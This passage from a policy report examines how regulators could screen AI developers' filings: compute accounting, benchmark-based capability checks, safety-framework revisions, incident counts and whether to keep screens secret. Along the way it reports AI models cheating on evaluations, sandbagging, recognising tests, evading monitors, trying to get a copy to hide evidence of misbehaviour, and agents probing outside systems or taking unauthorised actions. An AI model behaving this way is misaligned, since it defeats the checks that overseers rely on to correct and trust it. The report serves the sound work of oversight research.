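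Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count far more compute than the Commission does. They argue that narrow rules encourage developers to shift work into exempt categories, so a developer should count all the compute it used on the project, including compute for parent models and abandoned versions. But their rules are more lenient than the Commission's in two respects.

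| Work | Commission's guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training a parent model for distillation | Excluded | Included |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Included | Included |
| Abandoned experiments and versions | Excluded if they yielded only lessons for staff | Included |
| Fine-tuning done only to reduce risks to society | Included | Excluded, with a justification |
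| Training of an open model that another company released free | Included if the new model builds on its weights | Excluded |

The difference for a single model can be large. Suppose a developer trains a parent model with 200 billion parameters, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The parent then generates 2 trillion tokens of private training text. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer trains a smaller model on this text, using 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model's total is 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP under the guidelines, which is below the threshold, and 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP under the broader rules. Both totals are accurate, so a screen for false figures should flag neither. The developer may need to submit a separate notification for the parent if it puts that model on the market.

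Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 as a real example of misleading accounting. DeepSeek put the cost of training at less than $6 million, which left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful model whose reasoning it distilled into V3. But DeepSeek did disclose the distillation in its report, and stated that the cost excludes earlier research and experiments, so a reader can see much of what is missing. A filing that contained only a total would hide these omissions, which is a good argument for the itemised reports that Casper and colleagues propose. With separate entries for each kind of work, a regulator could add up the total under its own definition and compare two developers' entries for the same kind of work.

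The counting rules also weaken the check on implied utilisation. To save memory, many developers discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass, its chips perform about 8PD operations, but the guidelines allow it to leave out the repetition and report 6PD. Synthetic data can cause a larger discrepancy by raising the reported total above 6PD. In the guidelines' example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten. If the same model generates the samples and trains on them, each token kept takes 20 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to train on, so 6PD covers less than a quarter of the work that the developer must report.

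### The 30% margin

Even when everyone agrees on what to count, the guidelines allow an estimate that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used anywhere from 6.9 × 10^24 to nearly 1.29 × 10^25 FLOP.

A reported figure can show whether a model's training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP only if the figure is far from that threshold. The standard of accuracy allows the true total to differ from the reported figure by up to 30%. If a filing meets that standard, the true total is certain to be below the threshold when the reported figure is below 7.7 × 10^24, and certain to be above it when the reported figure exceeds 1.43 × 10^25. Between these two values, the reported figure could be below the threshold when the true total is above it, or the reverse. Two careful estimates of the same run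 can also differ by a factor of 1.86, since a true total of 10^25 could lawfully be reported as either 7.7 × 10^24 or 1.43 × 10^25.

The margin exists because providers often have to estimate their compute before training is finished, when they cannot know how many chips will fail or how efficiently the rest will run. The margin is harder to justify for a developer that has complete logs. Suppose the logs record 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer files an old estimate of 9.9 × 10^24. The filing is within 30% of the actual figure, but the duty to notify depends on the compute the developer actually used, and the company knows that it passed the threshold. A screen can't distinguish this company from one that lost its logs. Under the guidelines, providers are expected to document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty, so an inspector could at least ask when the company made the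 estimate and what it learned later.

### Bunching at 10^25 and 10^26

If developers under-report training compute to stay below a threshold, the reported figures should bunch just below it. Analysts could look for this with the density test described earlier, but the test needs many models. If twice as many models fall just below the threshold as just above it, the test raises a flag only when the analyst's window contains about 116 models below and 58 above. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a window from half to twice the threshold would run from 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

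Nobody knows how many models will fall in that window. Erben and colleagues projected the total number above 10^25 FLOP for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with uncertainty ranges spanning 25 to 2,007 models. Many of those would be too far above the threshold to be useful for the test. The window also empties as companies train larger models. If a company increases its training compute fivefold each year, its largest models pass through a fourfold window in about ten months.

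With a dozen models in the window, an official could instead count how many fall on each side of the threshold. Suppose ten are below and two above. The density test finds a gap of less than one standard error, which is far too small to flag. But if each model were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of ten or more below would be only about 2%. The weakness of this simpler test is that it assumes equal chances. Small models are cheaper, so there should be more of them. If honest reporting would put 65% of models in the lower half of the window, the chance rises to 15%.

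Honestly reported compute figures may also cluster near a threshold for reasons unrelated to the law. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that most leading models released in the two and a half years after OpenAI's GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. GPT-4 reportedly trained on about 25,000 A100 chips. At a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second per chip and 35% utilisation, three months of training would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and three times that is 6 × 10^25. A histogram would therefore show a cluster of models somewhat below the American threshold of 10^26, and an official might suspect the companies of avoiding it. Epoch AI's explanation is that developers had found cheaper ways to improve a model after pre-training.

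Regulators lack the data to test for a cluster of models just below the threshold, because providers below 10^25 FLOP do not notify the Commission, and California and New York do not ask for compute figures. Analysts would have to use outside estimates, and an error of 30% or more in each would hide a cluster at 95% of the threshold.

### Energy

Checking filings against records that the developer does not control could reveal more than comparing filings with each other. Energy records are an obvious candidate, since chips need electricity and the European form includes the energy used in a training run. Suppose each chip in the invented example above draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The true 13.3 million chip-hours would then take 18.7 million kilowatt-hours. If the developer reported only half the hours, that energy would imply 2.8 kilowatts per chip, which an engineer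 would find hard to believe.

Comparing reported energy with chip-hours works only if the energy figure comes from a meter. The AI Act accepts "known or estimated" consumption, and developers often estimate it from the chip-hours. Meta multiplied hours by the chips' rated peak power of 700 watts and adjusted for the data centre's efficiency. As a result, the carbon emissions on its model card come to 0.29 tonnes per thousand chip-hours for both the 1B and the 3B model. Comparing such an estimate with the chip-hours can't reveal a false report, because halving the reported hours would automatically halve the energy.

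A metered figure from the electricity supplier would be independent, but a meter usually covers a whole building, where other work may also be running. It also measures how long the chips ran rather than how much training they completed. The developer in the example could report its energy and hours truthfully, halve only its reported token count, and still show a utilisation of 20%.

### Chips and data centres

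Chip purchases mainly show which companies *could* have crossed a threshold. Erben and colleagues mention Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 20 hours, so the purchase is almost no evidence of the size of any one model. The same calculation is more useful for a small company. With 500 chips, it would need about 19 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator with reliable purchase records could stop worrying about it, unless it also rented chips.

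A large company uses its chips for many things besides the final training run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Under the Commission's guidelines, much of that compute would probably not count towards any model's total.

Satellite images and grid connections can reveal a data centre's size, and its power supply limits how many chips it can run. But a large training run can span more than one data centre. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, says on the web page *GPT-4.5* that the compute the company needed for that model "was not available as part of one cluster". An estimate based on a single site's power supply would have been too low.

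A register of data centres would have to include quite small ones to be useful in Europe. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, about 3,250 of those chips could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

### Cloud records

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which record each customer's use to bill for it. These records are probably the best outside evidence on chip-hours, because the cloud company creates them for its own purposes and would lose money by understating the use. They can also show whether thousands of chips were working together over a fast network, as they would in a large training run.

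In the running example, an invoice for 13.3 million chip-hours would stop the developer from halving the hours on its form, but it would not establish how much compute the run used. At utilisations from 20% to 60%, those hours could produce anything from 9.5 × 10^24 to 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The run may well have crossed the threshold, and the regulator would need utilisation logs or the number of tokens to check. If the invoice were for 2 million hours, the chips could have done at most 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP at their 16-bit peak, which is below the threshold, so the regulator could end its inquiry.

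Erben and colleagues point to some practical obstacles. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments. Some developers own their data centres or belong to the same company as their cloud provider, so their records would not be independent. A developer could also split its work among several providers, so that no single provider's records would cover all of it. The researchers suggest that a developer could instead ask its cloud provider for the records and submit them voluntarily as proof. This would help an honest developer whose figure looks odd, such as an implied utilisation of 5%.

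Researchers have also proposed chips that would log their own activity for inspectors to read. These logs could measure how much computation the chips did as well as how many hours they ran, but Erben and colleagues note that the technology doesn't exist yet and would need cooperation from chipmakers and governments around the world.

### Working backwards from capability

Erben and colleagues suggest one more check that requires no records. *Scaling laws* describe how a language model's prediction errors fall as its size, data and compute grow. In principle, a regulator could test a model and use these laws to calculate how much compute a model of that quality should have needed. If a developer reported 5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model as good as others that had used 5 × 10^25, the regulator would ask the developer to explain the difference.

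OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a good reason to distrust this method. Epoch AI estimates that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, despite being better at many useful tasks. The difference came from *post-training*, the work that follows pre-training. Until about September 2024, most language models received roughly 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Then developers learned to train models to reason at length before answering, which improved performance so much that they could cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same results.

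In Epoch AI's illustration, the older approach costs $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training, while the newer one achieves the same overall performance with $20 million and $2 million. A screen based on the older relationship between performance and compute would expect $202 million worth of compute from a company that had spent $22 million. It would flag the company's accurate report as too low by a factor of about nine.

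More compute does not guarantee a better model either. According to Epoch AI, Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat rival companies' best models. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he thinks OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. A capability screen would tend to miss developers that used a lot of compute but got poor results, even if they reported far less compute than they used.

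OpenAI has not confirmed Epoch AI's estimates, which rely on public information and cover only the final training run. GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Which model used more compute therefore depends on what a regulator counts.

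## Can reported capabilities, safety tests and incidents be screened?

Anyone with access to an AI model can retest its abilities, but nobody can rerun its training to count the operations. Test scores are also more plentiful than compute figures, because developers publish them to attract customers and outside groups test the same models. An official could therefore build a screen from public scores without waiting for filings from a few companies.

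### Predicting one score from the others

A model that does well on one *benchmark*, a standard set of questions or tasks, usually does well on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this to put models and benchmarks on a single scale:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's general ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the expected scores as close as possible to the actual ones. Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

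Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should therefore score 72%. Suppose a developer reports 45% for such a model. The residual is −27 points. To judge whether that is large, an official can use Epoch AI's formula for the standard deviation of scores around the expected value:

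2σ√(p(1 − p))

Here p is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's noise level. If σ is 0.10, the standard deviation is 9 points, and the reported score is three standard deviations below the expected score.

The model's ability is itself an estimate, though. If the official knew only that the model's ECI lay between 147 and 153, the expected score could be anything from 58% to 83%. If it were 58%, the reported 45% would be only 1.3 standard deviations below it.

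The official should also leave the suspect score out when estimating the model's ability. Epoch AI includes a model once it has four scores between 10% and 90%. With so few scores, a false one could shift the estimate enough to largely hide the discrepancy, as an outlier can in a regression.

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions of Ho and colleagues explained an average of about 81% of the variance in scores (R² = 0.81). If the scores on such a benchmark had a standard deviation of 25 points, the prediction errors would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so a developer that added 10 points to its score would not stand out.

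A developer can avoid detection by understating all its scores consistently. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty as ARC-AGI but a slope of only 0.08. The model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on it. If the developer reported 49% on WeirdML and 48% on ARC-AGI, both figures would fit a slightly weaker model with an ECI of 145, so the screen would not flag them.

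The method therefore works best for finding a single score that doesn't match the rest. That could be useful for checking reports of dangerous abilities, since a developer has reason to advertise its model's general skill but play down its hacking ability. One of the 38 benchmarks, Cybench, measures cybersecurity skills, so an official could predict a model's Cybench score from its results in other fields.

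### Honest causes of a large residual

Some developers concentrate on particular skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. They took this as weak evidence that Anthropic had put more effort into code and Google into images. A screen based on such predictions would have flagged both companies because of their different priorities.

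Epoch AI's *Overview* mentions separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. With such indices, an official could predict a coding score from other coding scores, so a model that is good at all kinds of coding would no longer look suspicious. But each prediction would depend on fewer tests, and a developer that inflated all its coding scores would pass the screen.

Contaminated training data can also raise a score without any dishonesty by the developer. Benchmark questions circulate on the web, and a developer that collects text from millions of pages may collect some of the answers too. Suppose a model could answer half the questions without having seen them, but it memorized the answers to 30% of them during training. It will score 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 50%, or 65%. The developer may not know that the extra 15 points came from memorization. Testing the model on new questions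 of the same difficulty would reveal the problem, but not whether the developer knew about it.

Errors in a benchmark have the opposite effect. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model will score about 90%, and the best models will seem to underperform.

Ho and colleagues tested their own rule for detecting a sudden acceleration in AI progress from the same kind of scores. In simulated data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation. A screen for individual false scores would have a different false alarm rate, which someone would have to measure before relying on the screen.

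### How far honest methods can differ

Test conditions can matter more than any of these causes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

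METR's result depended on how it counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs of the same model, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating general ability to time horizon. On that line, a 24-fold difference in time horizon corresponds to about four-fifths of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

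METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly because of its scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend. A capability screen would apply the same reasoning using a formula instead of judgement.

Even a change of test tasks can alter capability estimates. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. An official comparing an old estimate with a new one might have suspected that someone had altered the numbers.

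A model's test score also depends on its *harness*, the software that gives it tasks and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with another harness, which preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The test also cost less with the second harness, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

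TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that the model scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. The article also explains the source of a misleading comparison that TNW itself had published. Many reports compared the new model's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the 7.8% came from the standard harness. When both models use that harness, the new model's score is about 8 times as high, not 13.

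OpenAI had already complained about the standard conditions in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores to settings that discarded the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the higher score, but a customer who uses the model with the two settings enabled would also care more about that score.

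A regulator therefore needs to know the test conditions for each score before it calculates a residual. It could also compare the conditions used for different scores in the same filing. If a developer used its best harness for the scores it advertises and a basic one for its tests of dangerous abilities, the filing could make the model look safer than it is even if every number were accurate.

### Why a low score is harder to check

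As in Chicago, repeating a test can turn a suspicion into strong evidence. Suppose a developer claims that its model answers 90% of 200 questions correctly, and an official who repeats the test under the same conditions gets 70%. The difference is about five standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The developer has overstated the score or described the conditions wrongly.

Now suppose the developer reports that its model correctly answers only 20% of questions about building a weapon, and the official runs the test and also gets 20%. The model may know little about weapons, the testers may have made a weak effort, or the model or its testers may have deliberately lowered the score, which is called *sandbagging*.

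Weak testing effort can greatly change the result. If a model completes a dangerous task on 5% of its attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will probably report a failure, while one who allows 50 has a 92% chance of seeing at least one success. Even 100 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence, and only for the prompts and tools the tester used.

Who is responsible for a misleading score matters as much as the score itself. If staff deliberately chose weak prompts to keep a score below a danger threshold and presented the result as the model's best, the developer has committed strategic misreporting. If the model performed below its ability without the staff's knowledge, the developer filed a misleading score in good faith. An inspector could find instructions to the testers only in the first case.

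*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) explains mathematically why low scores are hard to interpret. It analyses a model's ability to tell inputs apart, which a task may require but which doesn't guarantee success. A model that can make every distinction its evaluator makes can also ignore some of them and answer like a weaker model, but no model can fake a distinction it is unable to make. Passing a test therefore establishes a minimum level of this ability, but no test of behaviour can establish a maximum.

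The answers alone therefore cannot reveal that a model is perfectly imitating a weaker one. Treating failure as a sign of concealment would make things worse, because in Mahran's analysis that rule flags every model that really is weaker and misses one that successfully poses as the evaluator's equal.

The proof concerns perfect imitation, and real models may imitate imperfectly. Mahran discusses published experiments in which adding random noise to a model's parameters exposed sandbagging, and others in which more intensive testing recovered abilities that had been concealed. But models that had information about a monitor sometimes evaded it, even when it had access to their reasoning. These experiments show that some sandbagging can be detected, but a regulator cannot get a detection rate for commercial models from them, because nobody knows which of those models are sandbagging.

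Repeating a test could reproduce a misleading result, because a model that recognises the test may behave differently in it than in ordinary use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the environment it was being evaluated in.

Limited access also restricts what outsiders can establish by repeating a test. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR did without company involvement, which is possible once a model is public. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR more access, including to the model's raw reasoning. In return, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

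### Comparing versions of a safety document

The disclosures American states receive are mostly prose, and comparing them across developers mainly reveals differences in style. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. How often a document used safety-related words depended more on who had written it than on how popular the model was. Meta and Google used many such words, while the Chinese developer of the Qwen models used few. A screen for documents with little safety language would mostly flag companies that write short documents.

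Comparing a developer's document with its earlier version avoids this problem. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) does this for safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. It covers 43 versions from twelve developers, along with whatever each company had published about its revisions.

Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions and recorded whether each one stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, moved to another document, disappeared, or was added. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what the commitment covered, what triggered it or how binding it was. Zhu then checked whether a reader of the company's own account of the revision would have learned about the change.

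Four of the pairs belonged to xAI, which had published no account of them. The other eight contained 392 material changes. The companies' accounts did not mention 118 of these, or 30%. For another 134, they named the commitment or the general type of commitment but not what had changed or in which direction. A reader could therefore not properly identify 252 of the changes, or 64%. This percentage depends on how finely one divides the text, and it fell to 49% when Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments.

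For example, an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for AI research at substantially faster progress than in 2020–2024, such as double the rate. The later version referred only to "historical rates", although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Across all twelve pairs, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies' accounts failed to identify 70% of the weakenings properly, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Changes in the same revision are not independent, so the usual significance test makes this difference look more certain than it is. But the difference was in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time if either direction were equally likely.

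Zhu used a Claude model for the first round of coding, then decided the doubtful cases. Zhu checked the coding with three repeat runs, a blind recoding of 249 disputed entries, and a second coding of 50 commitments by two other Claude models. The second coders agreed well on whether a change was material, but their agreement on whether a company had announced it fully or only partly fell below the usual standard for even tentative conclusions. Using their codes changed the main percentages by a few points but not the direction of the findings.

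No human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. All the automated coders came from Anthropic, and two of the eight revisions were to Anthropic's own framework. The coders could have shared mistakes that none of the checks caught, so an official would have to read both versions before acting on a particular change.

The eight revisions each contained an average of about 16 weakened commitments that the company's account had not properly identified. That is few enough for an official to send the developer the list and ask about each item. The EU's AI Office is well placed to do this because, as Zhu notes, companies following the Code of Practice must send it every update within five business days. The office should keep its own copies, because in nine cases companies replaced a file with changed text without giving it a new version label, and two of those replacements contained material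 changes.

An unannounced change to a commitment is not a false statement. Zhu explains that neither California nor the EU requires companies to list every altered commitment, and draws no conclusion about motive. Staff who write a summary may leave out other changes because they remember the additions they worked on. Comparing commitments cannot show whether a company kept them, but it can help an inspector choose which ones to check, such as a commitment that disappeared shortly before a launch that would have broken it.

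### What a low incident count means

A developer that reports few incidents may have safe models, or it may be bad at noticing what they do. The number it reports is

incidents that occurred × share detected × share of those reported

Suppose one developer has 50 reportable incidents and detects 90% of them, while another has 200 and detects 15%. If both report every incident they detect, the regulator receives 45 reports from the first and 30 from the second. The less safe developer looks safer, although neither has lied. The narrow legal definitions of an incident can lower the count further without making a report false.

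Events in 2026 show that early counts can be too low. An Anthropic model submitted some of its visa applications in May, but this came to light only in October, so a public count made in the summer would have missed it. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes an independent laboratory's finding that AI agents had responded to failed data searches by probing public data providers for security weaknesses as early as March. A count based only on developers' own detections could have missed that too.

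Lemieux and Abouzeid analysed 18 incidents from 2026, but they do not estimate how common such incidents are, because their record contains only cases that somebody noticed and disclosed. The record includes an unusual attempt at a systematic count, in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access and found that they took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs (8%). That rate applies to the institute's tasks and cannot be used to calculate the number of incidents in ordinary use.

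Direct tests have also found gaps in monitoring. METR's *Updates* reports that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October 2026, found new weaknesses. Because the testers were looking for weak points, their results do not show what share of ordinary incidents the systems miss.

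### Comparing counts with monitoring

A regulator could ask a developer what share of its models' activity it monitors and what share of the incidents in that activity it detects. One way to measure the second share is to stage harmless incidents and count how many the monitoring detects. Multiplying the two shares gives a rough figure for coverage, and dividing the number of reported incidents by coverage gives an estimate of how many occurred. The table shows two invented developers that report every incident they detect.

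| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of agent activity in the quarter | 2 million | 2 million |
| Share monitored | 90% | 20% |
| Share of staged incidents detected | 80% | 50% |
| Coverage | 72% | 10% |
| Incidents reported | 12 | 3 |
| Estimated incidents | 17 | 30 |

The estimates are imprecise because the counts are small. If incidents occur independently, the 95% range is about 9 to 29 incidents for Developer A and 6 to 88 for Developer B. An official could conclude only that B's three reports are poor evidence of safety, not that B is less safe than A. Even a report of no incidents is consistent with up to about 4 incidents if coverage is 72%, and up to about 30 if it is 10%.

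Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose disclosures that would supply some of these figures. Developers would describe how they monitor models used inside the company, how they have tested that monitoring, and how long models work without human direction. The researchers suggest developers could include these details in the internal-use summaries California requires.

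A developer could falsify its monitoring coverage as easily as its incident count. Honestly reported figures could also be misleading if staged incidents are easier to notice than real ones, or if the riskiest work is unmonitored.

Reports from outsiders, such as the owners of affected websites, provide another comparison. Suppose a developer records 40 incidents, outsiders record 15, and 6 appear on both lists. The developer recorded 6 of the outsiders' 15 incidents, or 40%. If it recorded the same share of all incidents, the total was about 40/0.4, or 100. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. With only 15 outside reports, the total could plausibly be from about 60 to 200.

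The calculation assumes that the developer is equally likely to notice an incident whether or not outsiders notice it. In practice, a victim may alert the developer, and a dramatic attack is easier for everyone to notice. Both would increase the overlap and make the estimated total too low. Outsiders will also rarely see an incident that stays within the company, such as a model tampering with its own monitoring.

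A fall in reported incidents can also be a warning sign. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents, but said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less visibly, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A regulator could therefore flag a sudden fall in reports and ask whether the developer had changed its models, training or monitoring.

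Repeating a standard outside test would give a count that doesn't depend on the developer's monitoring, but the test would need many runs. If the share of runs with unauthorised actions fell from 10 in 122 to 5 in 122, the difference would be only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. A larger test would solve that problem but wouldn't rule out that the model had recognised the test.

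## How should screens, secrecy, random audits and investigation be combined?

A regulator that has built a screen must decide how much to tell filers about it. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, gives individual tax returns a Discriminant Function (DIF) score, which predicts how likely an audit is to change the tax owed. Taxpayers know that the score exists but not how the IRS calculates it. A federal statute lets the agency withhold its selection standards if disclosing them would seriously impair enforcement.

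The main reason for secrecy is that a filer cannot aim for a cut-off it doesn't know. In the earlier example, the restaurant owner knew to report exactly $400,000 only because the tax office had announced its rule.

There are also good reasons to publish the screens. Outsiders can find mistakes in them, such as a wrong parameter count that produces an impossible utilisation for an honest developer. Developers that know officials will compare chip-hours with tokens can save the right logs from the start, and without those logs an honest developer may be unable to clear itself later. Publishing is also fairer, because a company that risks an investigation can reasonably ask what is expected of it.

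### Secret models in bank stress tests

The US Federal Reserve has argued with banks for years about whether to keep its stress test models secret. It uses these models each year to estimate how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession, and the result helps to set how much capital the bank must hold. Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyse whether banks should see the models before the test.

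In their model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, but the regulator's model gives only a rough estimate. The bank passes if the estimate is above a cut-off. If it fails, it must give up the risky asset and suffers a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

Suppose the safe asset always pays $1, while the risky one pays $2 in normal times and ω dollars in a crisis, where ω is between 0 and 1. There is a 20% chance of a crisis, in which a bank holding the risky asset would do $3.50 of damage to the rest of society. On average, the risky asset is worth 0.6 + 0.2ω dollars more than the safe one to the bank, and 0.2ω − 0.1 dollars more to society. The bank therefore always prefers the risky asset, but society is better off with it only if ω is above 0.5.

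If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank buys every risky asset that will pass, including one that it knows would be worth only 20 cents in a crisis. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank buys the asset only when

chance of passing ≥ c / (c + u)

where c is the cost of failing and u is the asset's value to the bank. For an asset with ω = 0.5, u is 0.7. A bank with a c of $2.10 therefore needs a 75% chance of passing. If the test passes such assets only half the time, the bank will turn them down, along with some better ones that society would want it to buy.

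The regulator can solve this by making the test easier, so that an asset with ω = 0.5 passes 75% of the time. The bank will then buy the assets that are good for society and avoid the others. Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy always beats full disclosure if the regulator can choose the cut-off freely.

The result can reverse when banks differ. A second bank with a c of only $0.10 would accept a 12.5% chance of passing, so under the easy test it would buy many harmful assets. A cut-off strict enough to prevent this would deter the first bank from buying good assets. Full disclosure is better if the banks differ enough and the regulator must give them all the same cut-off.

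The regulator could also give the bank partial information, such as whether the estimate is above a certain level. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a summary by the same two economists, explains that partial disclosure works best with a hard test when failing costs the bank little. When failing is very costly, an easy test and complete secrecy are better.

The bank in this model never lies. It makes a lawful choice that may be good or bad for society, so the argument against secrecy applies mainly to developers that might avoid a useful new training method because its figures would look odd. Developers should have little fear of being flagged if a flag leads only to a request for records. Zhao (2023) discusses gaming that is closer to false filing, in which banks submit reports that reveal little about their real risks.

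### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

In 2019, the Federal Reserve began to release more information about its stress test models, but not enough for a bank to reproduce them. In December 2024 it announced a wider revision, and banking groups sued it that month for more transparency. In October 2025 it published the models and proposed to take comments on them. One of its governors, Stephen Miran, said that the test had "not yet faced the rigorous testing that disclosure and public comment will provide", according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*.

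Another governor, Michael Barr, voted against the plan. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the models underestimate and make their balance sheets look safer at the time of the test. He also expected them to object only to the parts of the models that raised their capital requirements, so each round of comments would make the test easier. Changes to three of the models would already have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the previous two tests, although, according to the proposal, a change to a fourth model would largely offset this.

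The Federal Reserve adopted final rules for its bank stress tests on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will invite comments every year on the hypothetical recessions used in the tests and on important changes to the models. 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report, adds that the Federal Reserve will average each bank's last two results from 2028. The agency expects capital requirements to vary about half as much from year to year, without materially changing their overall level. Barr cast the only vote against the rules.

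It is too early to know whether banks will game the published models. Barr thinks one of his warnings has already come true. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026), he blamed the comment process for a proposal to leave banks' requirements at outdated levels instead of using the 2026 results.

Banks have a stronger claim to see stress-test models than AI developers have to see a screen, because a poor stress-test result can directly raise the amount of capital a bank needs. A flag only selects a filing for inspection, and the developer can still explain itself. An AI regulator should also take seriously Barr's point that nobody can "un-disclose" a model. Publishing a screen is just as irreversible, so a regulator that starts with a secret screen keeps the option to publish it later.

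### What to publish and what to hide

A regulator could publish the definitions, the records that developers must keep and the procedure that follows a flag, while hiding the cut-offs and the weight it gives to each check. Independent statisticians could review the hidden parts under a duty of confidentiality. This would keep most of the benefits of publication, though the secrecy might not last. With only a dozen companies, each query would reveal something about the screen, and the companies could share what they learned.

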